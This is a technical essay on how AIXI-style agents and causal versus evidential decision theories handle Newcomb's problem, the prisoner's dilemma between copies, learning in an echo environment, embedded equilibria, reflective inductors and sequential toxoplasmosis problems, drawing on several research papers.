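Ordinary AIXI can't represent a predictor that is right about it in every situation, but a predictor in Newcomb's problem only has to be right about one choice. The simplest candidate always predicts two-boxing and leaves the opaque box empty. AIXI's mixture contains a very short program that does this. If the argument that AIXI takes both boxes is correct, this predictor is never wrong about AIXI, and AIXI gets $1,000.

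If linked programs start with enough weight, AIXI takes only one box and gets nothing. It then discards the linked programs that predicted a million dollars and will probably take both boxes next time.

A computable predictor can leave the box empty for AIXI and still fill it for some one-boxers. It could examine each agent's design, predict two-boxing if it finds the AIXI equation, and analyze other designs case by case, filling the box for any agent it can show to be a one-boxer. No program can correctly analyze every possible design, but this one is still computable and treats AIXI exactly as before. It therefore answers the objection from AIXI's defenders that a box that is always empty isn't Newcomb's problem, since a one-boxer would get nothing either.

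They also object that AIXI should be able to outwit any computable predictor, since it can simulate the predictor perfectly once it has identified the right program. This helps in Death in Damascus, because AIXI can work out where Death is going and choose the other city. In Newcomb's problem, AIXI can work out what is in the box, but under every fixed program it should take both boxes whatever it finds, so a predictor that expects two-boxing will be right even if AIXI knows the prediction.

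## What agents that predict their own actions can learn, and when they cooperate

An agent with a joint mixture can take one box in Newcomb's problem because its own action shifts the weights of its hypotheses. But those shifts can make it harder for the agent to learn how its environment works.

### An environment that echoes the action

Wyeth and Hutter test joint AIXI's mixture in a very simple environment. In each cycle the agent chooses 0 or 1 and receives that number as its reward, with no other observation.

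AIXI's own mixture learns to predict this environment whatever the agent does. The environment has some prior weight w and assigns probability 1 to every reward, so the mixture's probability for the whole sequence of rewards never falls below w. That probability is the product of the probabilities the mixture gives to each cycle's reward, given the history so far. If infinitely many of these were below 0.9, or any other number less than 1, the product would shrink to zero, so they must approach 1.

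Joint AIXI's mixture has no such guarantee. Wyeth and Hutter prove that for some infinite sequence of actions, the probability the mixture assigns to the rewards shrinks to zero, even though each reward repeats the action before it. They adapt a 2011 theorem by Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane, who showed that Solomonoff's predictor can fail to learn that every second bit of a sequence copies the bit before it.

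Hypotheses in a joint mixture also have to predict the actions, and predicting actions well can make up for predicting rewards badly. Suppose that under hypothesis A, actions are random and the environment always echoes them. Hypothesis B predicts the actions better, but under it, each action has a 40% chance of ending all further output.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the action taken | 0.5 | 0.9 |
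| Probability of the correct reward | 1 | 0.6 |
| Product | 0.5 | 0.54 |

In a joint mixture, B's weight relative to A grows by 8% per cycle, so it is 47 times as large after 50 cycles. AIXI would compare only the second row, so B's relative weight would instead fall by a factor of more than a hundred billion.

A version of B that never stopped would soon overtake both, but such a version may not exist. B might stop because a calculation inside it never finishes, and no program can always tell such a calculation from a slow one that will finish.

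One mixture "dominates" another if it gives every sequence at least a fixed fraction of the other's probability. This usually guarantees that the first mixture can learn whatever the second can. In the echo environment, AIXI's mixture gives the rewards a probability of at least w, while the probability under joint AIXI's mixture goes to zero, so joint AIXI's mixture doesn't dominate AIXI's. Wyeth and Hutter conjecture that AIXI's mixture doesn't dominate joint AIXI's either.

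### Whether joint AIXI would ever fail this way

The bad action sequences have to be uncomputable. If a program could print the actions, a slightly longer program could print the whole history, with each action followed by its echo. If that longer program were 1,000 bits long, the joint mixture would always give the history a probability of at least about 2^−1000, so its predictions would have to approach certainty, as AIXI's do.

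This doesn't rule out problems, because joint AIXI is harder to compute than its hypotheses. Wyeth and Hutter could not find a useful guarantee about its actions, so they assumed the worst case, in which an adversary chooses them. They don't know whether joint AIXI, choosing its own actions, would ever produce a bad sequence.

In the echo environment, the best policy is to choose 1 every time. Any agent that eventually settles on 1 produces a computable history and learns the rule. To fail to learn the rule, joint AIXI would have to keep going back to 0 in a pattern that no program can reproduce, and it would need an odd reason to do that. This failure is harder to rule out in environments where the best action keeps changing.

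### Two ways to repair the learning

Wyeth and Hutter show that a small change to the mixture removes the problem in deterministic environments. Solomonoff's mixture is a semimeasure, so its probabilities for the next symbol can add up to less than one. Normalising it means dividing each probability by their total:

$$\hat\xi_U(x_t\mid x_{<t})=\frac{\xi_U(x_t\mid x_{<t})}{\sum_{x'}\xi_U(x'\mid x_{<t})}$$

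If the environment is deterministic and the interaction never ends, the probability that the normalised mixture assigns to the correct percept approaches 1, whatever actions the agent takes.

Without normalisation, the mixture fails because it keeps giving significant probability to the sequence ending. Normalising doesn't change the ratio between the probabilities of the right and wrong rewards, so the wrong reward's probability must already have become negligible. For example, the original mixture might give the right reward a probability of 0.6, the wrong one 0.001, and the end of the sequence 0.399. After normalisation, the right reward has a probability of 0.998.

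Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the result extends to environments that involve chance, though the question is open. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a predictor who is right 99% of the time and whose mistakes nobody can foresee.

Their percept-only mixture, which seems to give some weight to both CDT and EDT, avoids the problem without normalisation. It dominates AIXI's mixture, so it learns the echo environment on every sequence of actions. But an agent using it takes one box only if hypotheses in which the reward depends on the action have enough weight, much as AIXI does with linked programs.

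### Learning with a grain of truth

Meulemans and colleagues get a stronger result by assuming a grain of truth. For their agents, this means that the mixture gives positive weight to the true universe, including the agent's own policy. They prove that the agent's predictions of its entire future, actions and percepts, then converge to the true probabilities with probability one. The universe doesn't have to be stable, so it can contain other agents that are still learning.

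The agent's total prediction error, measured in bits, is at most −log₂ w, where w is the prior weight of the true universe. For the two copies in the earlier example, this limit is about 1,520 bits under a prior that lets them share code and 2,500 bits under an independent prior. These are upper limits, so the actual errors under the two priors can be equal. But Meulemans and colleagues prove that, averaged over universes according to the agent's own prior, the correlated prior never predicts worse than the independent one built from it.

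The assumption is harder to satisfy than it is for AIXI. The true environment does not depend on AIXI's prior, but a universe includes the agent's policy, which depends on the prior. If a designer adds a missing universe to the prior, the agent may act differently, and a different universe would then be the true one.

Like AIXI, the agent can also stay wrong about what would follow from an action it never takes.

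### The prisoner's dilemma between two copies

Meulemans and colleagues use these rewards for the prisoner's dilemma, where higher numbers are better:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 0 |
| Defect | 3 | 1 |

Let c be the probability that your partner cooperates if you do, and d the probability that your partner cooperates if you defect. On the evidential calculation, cooperating is worth 2c and defecting is worth 3d + (1 − d) = 1 + 2d. Cooperating is therefore better when

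$$c-d>\tfrac12$$

So your cooperation has to raise the probability of your partner's cooperation by more than 50 percentage points. If your partner makes the same choice as you with probability q, whichever choice that is, then c = q and d = 1 − q, and you should cooperate if q is above 75%:

| Chance that your partner matches you | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 2.0 |
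| 75% | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 100% | 2.0 | 1.0 |

The threshold depends on the payoffs. With the prison terms used earlier, it would be two-thirds. A CDT agent defects at any level of correlation.

### How copies can recognize each other

Agents don't need to be told that they are copies. Meulemans and colleagues describe two identical agents who play many rounds and care only about the current round's reward. Each starts with credence α that its partner has the same policy, and credence 1 − α that its partner's policy was drawn independently from the same prior as its own. All the policies are deterministic.

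The agents have the same beliefs and break ties in the same way, so they always make the same move. Suppose they have both defected for k rounds. Let m be the prior probability that a randomly drawn policy would have defected in all of those rounds. Given the agent's own moves, the copy hypothesis predicted its partner's moves with certainty, while the independent hypothesis gave them probability m. The agent's credence that its partner is a copy is now

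$$p=\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+(1-\alpha)\,m}$$

A copy will match the agent's next move, and an independent partner's move doesn't depend on what the agent does. Therefore c − d = p, and the agent cooperates when p > ½, which happens when α > m / (1 + m).

Here is an example with α = 0.2 and made-up values of m:

| Rounds of mutual defection | m | Credence in a copy | Advantage of cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
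| 0 | 1 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 | −0.33 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.45 | −0.09 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.56 | +0.11 |

Both agents defect three times and cooperate in the fourth round. They keep cooperating, because each further match can only raise p.

But m never falls below the prior weight of policies that keep defecting against a defector. If that weight is 0.1, two identical agents that start with α = 0.05 never become more than 34% confident that their partner is a copy, and they defect forever, even though their beliefs fit everything they observe.

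Meulemans and colleagues argue that α should be large, because universes whose agents share code have shorter programs. I don't think this settles the matter, because the main rival hypothesis, a partner who always defects, is much simpler. If describing such a partner takes ten bits and an instruction to run the agent's own program a second time takes twenty, the copy hypothesis starts with about a thousandth of the rival's prior weight, and mutual defection never closes the gap. Other evidence could close it, such as the agent seeing its partner's source code and recognizing it as its own, which wouldn't fit a partner who always defects.

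An agent that doesn't treat its action as evidence can learn to cooperate in the same way. Meulemans and colleagues replace the copy hypothesis with an environment that sets the partner's move to match the agent's. This is a linked program, and if its prior weight is α, the formula and the threshold are the same. They object that this agent wrongly believes its cooperation causes its partner's, and that a large α is harder to justify for such an environment. So for this game, the practical difference between AIXI and an agent with a joint mixture is again which hypotheses have short programs.

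### Equilibria that allow cooperation

Mutual cooperation in a single round isn't a Nash equilibrium, because an agent can raise its reward from 2 to 3 by defecting while its partner's policy of cooperating stays fixed.

Meulemans and colleagues propose two alternatives. In one, the *subjective embedded equilibrium*, each agent treats its own actions as evidence and follows the policy that is best according to its beliefs. Those beliefs correctly predict what the agents actually do and see, but beliefs about actions that nobody takes may be wrong and may differ between agents.

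Two agents who believe that they are copies can cooperate in such an equilibrium. But if they are certain to cooperate, they can't calculate what defecting would be evidence for, because that would mean dividing by zero. Meulemans and colleagues avoid this problem with a series of beliefs that approach certainty. Each belief gives mutual cooperation a probability of 1 − ε and mutual defection a probability of ε. However small ε is, an agent that defects expects its partner to defect too, so defecting is worth 1 and cooperating is worth 2.

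The result depends on how the agents approach certainty. If they assigned ε to the outcomes in which only one of them defects, an agent that defected would expect its partner to cooperate. Defecting would then be worth 3, and mutual cooperation would not be an equilibrium.

An *embedded equilibrium* removes this freedom by giving all the agents the same distribution q over the universes that are possible given how the agents are related. For example, a designer might always make a program play against itself. If ν is the true universe, an agent with history h evaluates action a using

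$$P(e\mid h\,a)=\begin{cases}\nu(e\mid h\,a) & \text{if } \nu(h\,a)>0\\ q(e\mid h\,a) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Every Nash equilibrium is an embedded equilibrium for a q that keeps the other agents' policies fixed. Mutual cooperation is also an embedded equilibrium for a q under which the players always make the same choice.

In game theory, Robert Aumann's correlated equilibrium allows for correlated choices by having players act on private signals from a common source, but it doesn't lead to cooperation here. If both players receive a signal to cooperate, a player who ignores hers still expects her partner to follow his, so she defects.

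| Equilibrium | What an agent expects if it deviates | Can it include mutual cooperation in one round? |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | The others keep their policies | No |
| Correlated | The others keep following their signals | No |
| Subjective embedded | Whatever its own beliefs imply | Yes |
| Embedded | Whatever the shared distribution q implies | Yes, if q links the players |

### What the agents converge to

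Meulemans and colleagues prove that their agents eventually play an approximate subjective embedded equilibrium in an infinitely repeated game where players see one another's moves and know their own rewards. For this to hold, each agent needs a grain of truth and must give every action a positive probability after every history. If all the agents also have the same mixture, their play approaches that of an approximate embedded equilibrium. If their priors treat all the players' policies as independent, their play approaches a Nash equilibrium instead.

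The shared mixture is a real restriction. Kalai and Lehrer showed that if ordinary Bayesian agents in these games have wrong beliefs only about actions they don't take, the outcome is unaffected, because some Nash equilibrium leads to the same play. Meulemans and colleagues show that this result fails for their own agents by giving a subjective embedded equilibrium whose play no embedded equilibrium reproduces.

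The guarantee is much weaker when agents observe different things or have to learn what rewards their actions bring. They still converge to a correlated version of the subjective equilibrium, with their private histories serving as the signals. But Meulemans and colleagues prove that in this setting *any* set of deterministic policies is a subjective embedded equilibrium for some beliefs. This is because agents can hold dogmatic beliefs like those that can keep AIXI following an arbitrary policy. An agent that treats its actions as evidence can get stuck in an additional way, because it can take its own deviation as a sign that it lives in a bad universe. We therefore can infer almost nothing from convergence to a subjective equilibrium about whether the agents cooperate, or even do well.

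Agents that plan only a fixed number of steps ahead and then rely on their self-model are another exception. Catt and colleagues showed that Self-AIXI, which looks one step ahead, comes to act like an agent that plans over its whole future, provided that unusual actions don't lead to situations where its self-model is especially far from optimal. They conjectured that all reasonable sets of hypotheses meet this condition. Meulemans and colleagues disprove the conjecture. For any fixed number of steps, they construct a universal machine and a computable environment in which the agent never converges to the best response to its own beliefs, even with a grain of truth.

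Suppose an agent always presses "up", and a large reward requires pressing "down" twice in a row. A one-step planner considers pressing "down" once and predicts that it will then go back to "up", so the first press looks pointless. The agent therefore keeps pressing "up", and its self-model stays accurate. An agent that looks two steps ahead would find this reward but could miss one that takes three presses. Meulemans and colleagues show that the agents converge if they look further ahead as time passes, without limit.

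### The reflective universal inductor

These theorems assume a grain of truth, so Meulemans and colleagues also show, in two ways, that a mixture with a wide range of hypotheses can have one. The first uses reflective oracles, which answer questions about machines that can consult the same oracle. The second uses the *reflective universal inductor*, which they introduce.

The inductor is a mixture ρ over programs that can query ρ itself. A program submits a history h, a possible next bit b and a number p, and an oracle returns whether ρ(b | h) is greater than p. If ρ(b | h) equals p, the oracle may answer at random, as a reflective oracle may.

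A program can find ρ's prediction to any desired accuracy by asking questions that each halve the range of possible values. Ten questions narrow the range to less than a thousandth of its original size.

The definition is circular, as it is for a reflective oracle, but Meulemans and colleagues prove that a consistent solution exists for every suitable prior, including Solomonoff's. They don't prove that it is unique. Because a solution exists, a program can describe a universe containing agents that use ρ to predict one another, and that universe is among the hypotheses that ρ mixes. If the agents plan further ahead and more accurately over time, they have a grain of truth and converge to an approximate subjective equilibrium.

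The two constructions have different strengths:

| | Reflective oracle | Reflective universal inductor |
|---|---|---|
| What programs can ask about | Any machine that uses the oracle | The mixture's own predictions |
| If a program never prints its next bit | The oracle assigns the missing probability to 0 or 1 | The missing probability stays out of the mixture |
| Agents' priors | Can differ | Must be the same |
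| Questions per bit of output | Unlimited | A limit that the program sets before it asks |
| Planning | Over the whole future | A finite number of steps, approximately |

The inductor is closer to Solomonoff's original method because it doesn't assign outputs to programs that print nothing. But agents that use it can't plan exactly over an infinite future, since that could take infinitely many questions. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) also studies Solomonoff's method, and cites both the 2011 theorem on selected bits and the papers on reflective oracles.

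With either construction, all the agents must consult the same oracle. Meulemans and colleagues call this a kind of "precomputed consistency", because the oracle's answers already fit together before the agents interact. They leave open how agents could learn to predict one another without it. They also expect that any practical approximation, such as a neural network, will probably lack a grain of truth, and they don't know how much of the theory would still hold.

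## Causal and evidential choice over many steps

Everitt and colleagues study planning without learning. They give an agent an accurate model of its environment, including beliefs about the agent's own actions, and work out what causal and evidential decision theory recommend when the agent must act more than once.

### What the separated model leaves out

Everitt and colleagues start from Savage's scheme, which separates the agent from the environment. The outcome probabilities it needs are clear for a chess program, because the game receives no information about the program except its moves. A predictor has other information about the agent, so conditioning on an action and intervening on it give different probabilities. Savage's scheme uses only one of these probabilities and doesn't specify which, so Everitt and colleagues conclude that it can't properly state Newcomb's problem.

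David Wolpert and Gregory Benford went further and claimed that Newcomb's problem is incompletely specified, because the prediction could either depend statistically on the choice or be independent of it. Neal (2026) replies in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* that a prediction independent of the choice would show no skill, so the second reading drops the problem's defining feature. This defends the puzzle well but doesn't help Savage's scheme, which cannot represent the dependence.

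Everitt and colleagues represent the dependence between actions and the environment through the hidden state s. Their model μ gives the probability of each hidden state, of each action given the hidden state and the history, and of each percept given the hidden state, the history and the action. Every action has positive probability in every hidden state, so the agent can always condition on it. The agent has a fixed last cycle, m, which keeps its plans stable. An agent that always looked ten cycles ahead could keep revising its plans.

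### Three theories for many steps

All three of their theories value an action by adding the reward from the next percept to the value of what follows:

$$V(h\,a_t)=\sum_{e_t}P(e_t)\,\big[u(e_t)+V(h\,a_t\,e_t)\big]$$

Here h is the history before cycle t, and u is the reward. The theories differ in the probability they use for P(e_t):

| Theory | Probability of the next percept | What the agent treats as evidence |
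|---|---|---|
| Action-evidential | μ(e_t \| h, a_t) | Its next action |
| Policy-evidential | μ(e_t \| h, π_{t:m}) | Everything it plans to do until cycle m |
| Causal | μ(e_t \| h, do(a_t)) | Neither |

An action-evidential agent asks what its next action reveals, while a policy-evidential agent asks what its whole plan reveals about the kind of agent it is. (Joint AIXI is action-evidential.)

Everitt and colleagues prove that a theory in which the agent intervenes on its whole plan is the same as the causal theory, so there is no distinct fourth theory. Intervening on a later action removes the arrows into it, so the action carries no information about earlier events, and it comes too late to cause the next percept.

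The proof depends on what the agent intervenes on. Everitt and colleagues' graph has a node for each action but none for the policy that selects the actions. MacDermott and colleagues use a diagram that includes a policy node. In that diagram, a causal agent that chooses its policy before taking its observations into account has a good reason to take one box, because its policy influences the forecast. MacDermott and colleagues call this decision theory updateless CDT.

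If a policy-evidential agent plans to do something very improbable whenever it rains, conditioning on the plan makes rain less likely. Such agents might therefore seem prone to wishful planning. Everitt and colleagues reply that the theory only allows plans the agent will still prefer when the time comes. Once it is raining, the improbable action is usually not the best one.

### The hidden-state result

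The action-evidential and causal probabilities can both be written as averages over the hidden state:

$$\mu(e_t\mid h\,a_t)=\sum_s \mu(s\mid h\,a_t)\,\mu(e_t\mid s,h\,a_t)$$

$$\mu(e_t\mid h,do(a_t))=\sum_s \mu(s\mid h)\,\mu(e_t\mid s,h\,a_t)$$

The two formulas differ only in whether the agent's belief about s takes the coming action into account. If there is only one hidden state, its probability is 1 in both formulas, so the two theories agree. A policy-evidential agent may still disagree with them, because its planned actions can also be evidence about chance events.

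Everitt and colleagues point out that summing the probability of each history over all the hidden states turns any model into one with a single hidden state. The merged model gives every history the same probability as before, so the evidential agents behave as they did, but the causal agent now agrees with the action-evidential one. In Newcomb's problem, the merged model does not fix the contents of the opaque box before the agent acts. The box is full with probability 0.99 if the agent takes one box and 0.01 if it takes both. A causal agent using this model therefore computes the evidential values and takes one box.

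### The environment program as the hidden state

When this is applied to AIXI, the hidden state is the unknown environment program. The formulas also need a probability for each action, which AIXI's programs don't supply. Wyeth and Hutter show that any such environment can be represented as a joint distribution by pairing it with an agent that picks every action with equal probability. Each action is then equally likely under every program, so taking it doesn't change the programs' weights, and the action-evidential and causal theories lead to the same choices however many programs there are. As long as the programs keep printing, planned actions carry no information either, so all three theories lead to the same choices as AIXI.

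*Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox* (2020) describes this feature of AIXI as a restriction on its environment, which cannot make the reward for a decision depend on how uncertain AIXI was about making that decision. The paper proves an impossibility theorem using a problem where rewards depend on the agent's policy. The theorem does not apply to AIXI because AIXI's framework excludes such problems.

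The choice of hidden state therefore decides whether the two theories disagree at all, and what a causal agent does in Newcomb's problem:

| What the hidden state contains | Action-evidential agent | Causal agent |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed program that doesn't predict the agent's actions | Both boxes | Both boxes |
| The agent's disposition and the contents of the box | One box | Both boxes |
| Nothing, because the modeler has merged the states in the second row | One box | One box |

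The merged model in the last row is a linked program with a fallible predictor. Everitt and colleagues say that the modeler must decide which uncertainty to put in the hidden state and which to attribute to chance, and that it is an open question what general principle should guide this choice. In AIXI, the prior's weights on fixed and linked programs determine this division.

### The parasite and the kitten

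In the toxoplasmosis problem, a parasite makes people both ill and fond of cats. Everitt and colleagues suppose that half of all agents have the parasite. When offered a kitten, infected agents pet it 80% of the time and healthy ones 20% of the time. Illness has a utility of −10 and petting has a utility of 1. By Bayes' rule, the probability of infection is 0.8 for an agent that pets the kitten and 0.2 for one that doesn't.

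| | Evidential value | Causal value |
|---|---|---|
| Pet the kitten | 0.8 × (−9) + 0.2 × 1 = −7 | 0.5 × (−9) + 0.5 × 1 = −4 |
| Don't pet it | 0.2 × (−10) + 0.8 × 0 = −2 | 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 0 = −5 |

The sequential version adds a doctor, who charges 4 and removes the parasite. If an infected agent doesn't see the doctor, it falls ill at once with probability 0.8, and otherwise meets a kitten first and falls ill afterwards. A healthy agent that stays away always meets a kitten. Leike and Everitt published code that computes the value of each plan:

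| Plan | Action-evidential | Policy-evidential | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| See the doctor | −4 | −4 | −4 |
| Stay away and pet any kitten | −6.07 | −6.89 | −4.40 |
| Stay away and refuse any kitten | −4.29 | −3.55 | −5 |

The causal agent sees the doctor. Both evidential agents would refuse to pet a kitten, but only the policy-evidential agent treats this future refusal as evidence that it is healthy now, so it skips the doctor.

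That last result depends partly on the model's requirement that the agent act in every cycle. An agent that has already fallen ill therefore makes a meaningless second choice, and the model gives each option a probability of ½. Conditioning on the plan then halves the weight of the histories in which the agent falls ill at once. Without the meaningless choice, the plan to stay away and refuse is worth about −5.1, and the policy-evidential agent sees the doctor too. The original result returns if the agent conditions on a disposition to refuse kittens, whether or not it meets one. The agent's probability of infection is then 0.2, and staying away is worth −2.

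The causal theory has its own difficulty, because all three theories treat past actions as evidence about the hidden state and the causal agent intervenes only on the action it is about to take. Suppose the illness appears one cycle after the agent decides about the kitten, with no news in between. By then the decision is part of the history, so the causal formula gives illness a probability of 0.8 if the agent petted the kitten and 0.2 if it didn't. Petting is worth 1 − 8 = −7 and refusing is worth −2, so the causal agent refuses, as an evidential agent would. An agent that updates only on percepts, as AIXI does, avoids this because it values petting at −4 and refusing at −5, however late the illness appears.

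Ahmed, in *Sequential Choice and the Agent's Perspective*, argues that this change in how an agent treats its choices counts against CDT. While making a choice, a CDT agent ignores what that choice is evidence for, but the evidence is relevant to its later decisions. Ahmed concludes that some sequences of choices guarantee a CDT agent a loss. An agent that ignores its past actions altogether can also lose money. Suppose it has taken both boxes and still thinks the opaque box is equally likely to be full or empty. It would pay $40 for a ticket worth $100 if the box is full, although with a 99% accurate predictor the ticket is worth only $1 on average.

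### Paying for a contract

In Newcomb's problem with precommitment, the agent can pay $300,000 before the prediction for a contract that charges it $2,000 if it takes both boxes. Once it has signed, taking one box is $1,000 better whatever the opaque box holds. Even a causal agent then takes one box, so the predictor fills it and the agent nets $700,000. The causal agent signs because it expects only $501,000 without the contract. An evidential agent refuses because it expects to take one box anyway and get $990,000.

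The $501,000 figure is correct only if the causal agent considers a full box as likely as an empty one. If it knows it will take both boxes, it should expect only $11,000 without the contract, and it would pay up to $989,000 to sign. AIXI can make the same calculation, because a chronological program can simulate a predictor who sees a contract AIXI has already signed. After the prediction, the contract can no longer affect the contents of the box, so a causal agent has no reason to pay for it.

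Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, find the same dependence on timing in a CDT agent that can rewrite itself. The agent is about to be copied and will then play a single prisoner's dilemma against the copy. If it chooses before the copying, it rewrites itself to cooperate. If it chooses afterwards, it leaves its program alone, because each copy regards the other's decision about rewriting as independent of its own. A CDT agent can therefore correct its behavior toward predictors who study it later, but someone who already has its original source code can still exploit it.

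### Looking into the box

In another variation, the agent may look into the opaque box for free before it chooses. An evidential agent would rather not know the contents and a causal agent doesn't care, just as when the predictor threatens to reveal them.

The two evidential theories disagree about how much an agent loses by looking. Choosing to look is not evidence about the contents, so an action-evidential agent values looking and then taking both boxes at $501,000. A policy-evidential agent treats its plan to take both as evidence that the box is empty, so it values the same plan at $11,000. Both expect $990,000 if they don't look, so the action-evidential agent would pay up to $489,000 to avoid looking and the policy-evidential agent up to $979,000. If the predictor is 99% accurate about agents who look, the policy-evidential estimate is correct.

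A policy-evidential agent would also assign a value of $990,000 to looking and then taking one box, but it would abandon this plan once it had seen the contents.

An agent that looks inside the box first can also defeat any predictor, by taking only that box if it is empty and both boxes if it is full. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this problem by making the prediction depend on the agent's decision rule instead of its decision, as in the version with two transparent boxes.

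### Winning

The table shows what each theory recommends in the five problems, and which choices Everitt and colleagues count as winning:

| Problem | Action-evidential | Policy-evidential | Causal | Winning choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb | One box | One box | Both boxes | One box |
| Newcomb with a contract | Refuse, one box | Refuse, one box | Sign, one box | Refuse, one box |
| Newcomb with looking | Don't look, one box | Don't look, one box | Indifferent to looking, both boxes | Indifferent to looking, one box |
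| Toxoplasmosis | Don't pet | Don't pet | Pet | Pet |
| Sequential toxoplasmosis | Doctor, don't pet | No doctor, don't pet | Doctor, pet | Doctor, pet |

They define winning as getting the most utility, even if that takes "crazy decisions". They conclude that neither theory is final, because CDT falls short in the Newcomb problems and EDT falls short in the toxoplasmosis problems.

Two-boxers would object that a one-boxer wins more only because she faces a fuller box. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, objects that authors often say one theory outperforms another without defining good performance. Sjölander proposes a policy-maker's standard, which compares the average utility if everyone followed one theory with the average if everyone followed another. By this standard, CDT does at least as well as EDT if agents have correct beliefs and their theory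 affects their utility only through their actions. In the parasite case, half the agents are infected whatever they do, and a population of CDT agents averages −4 while a population of EDT agents averages −5.

In Newcomb's problem, an agent's decision theory can also affect the prediction. Let Δ be the increase in the probability that the predictor forecasts two-boxing when the population switches from EDT to CDT. CDT does better only if Δ is less than the small prize divided by the large one, which is 0.001 with the standard prizes. Δ would easily exceed this if the predictor reads source code. If the predictor uses only age and education, Δ might be zero, in which case two-boxing does better. Everitt and colleagues' verdict on Newcomb's problem is therefore right by this standard if the predictor responds to how the agent decides.

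Their verdict on EDT in the toxoplasmosis problem is open to a different objection. Sjölander notes, about the older smoking version of the problem, that the choices of EDT and CDT agents depend only on their theory and their beliefs, so a hidden condition can influence the choice only if some people follow neither theory. In a form of the tickle defense, an EDT agent that knows its own choice depends only on its theory and beliefs could conclude that the 80% and 20% figures don't apply to it, and so pet the kitten.

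Soares and Fallenstein give a case against EDT that they say the tickle defense doesn't cover. A trading program assigns a 0.4% chance to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher knows whether there is a scandal and can predict the program perfectly. The researcher asks the program for $100 million only if there is no scandal and it will pay, or there is a scandal and it won't. Once the program receives the request, paying is evidence that there is no scandal, so an EDT agent pays. On average, such an agent loses $100.2 million, while an agent that always refuses loses $0.6 million.

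Refusing clearly wins by Sjölander's standard. But among agents who receive the request, those who pay lose $100 million and those who refuse lose $150 million, so an evidential decision theorist who compares only agents with the same information can still say that paying wins. As with the argument that one-boxers end up richer, we have to decide which agents to compare before we can say which choice wins.

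There is a stronger reason to think neither theory is final. If you rename the empty box "infected" and two-boxing "petting", Newcomb's problem becomes a toxoplasmosis problem with higher stakes. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) makes this point about the smoking version, where EDT and CDT agents can reuse their models of Newcomb's problem with the labels changed. If the numbers are also the same, no theory that uses only those models can recommend both one-boxing and petting. To recommend both, a theory must consider that the predictor responds to how the agent makes decisions and the parasite doesn't.

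### Links between copies

Everitt and colleagues also point out that causal graphs leave out logical connections, such as the one between your choice in the prisoner's dilemma and that of an opponent with your source code.

An ordinary causal graph can represent part of this connection. MacDermott and colleagues draw the shared source code as a common cause of both players' policies, and an evidential agent using this graph cooperates. A causal agent using it defects, because intervening on its own policy changes only its own copy of the compiled program. They therefore draw a second graph with an arrow from the agent's policy to its twin's. Intervening on the policy in this graph means supposing that the source code compiles differently everywhere, and an agent that reasons this way cooperates.

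Nobody yet knows how to construct such graphs in general. Soares and Fallenstein ask how an agent would recognize its own algorithm in a program written in another language, or represent an opponent who copies its choice 80% of the time and does the opposite otherwise. MacDermott and colleagues add that nobody knows how to measure the effects of a logical intervention. An experimenter can assign actions or policies to agents at random, but can't make a program's source code yield a different result from the one it yields.

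MacDermott and colleagues suggest that an updateless form of EDT may be an adequate substitute. It conditions on the agent's decision rule and ignores what the agent has observed, so it needs only statistics about how agents with different rules fare. An agent that follows it cooperates with a twin and takes one box in Newcomb's problem, even when both boxes are transparent. A policy-evidential agent also treats its plan as evidence, but it conditions on its observations too, so it takes both boxes once it has seen what is in them.
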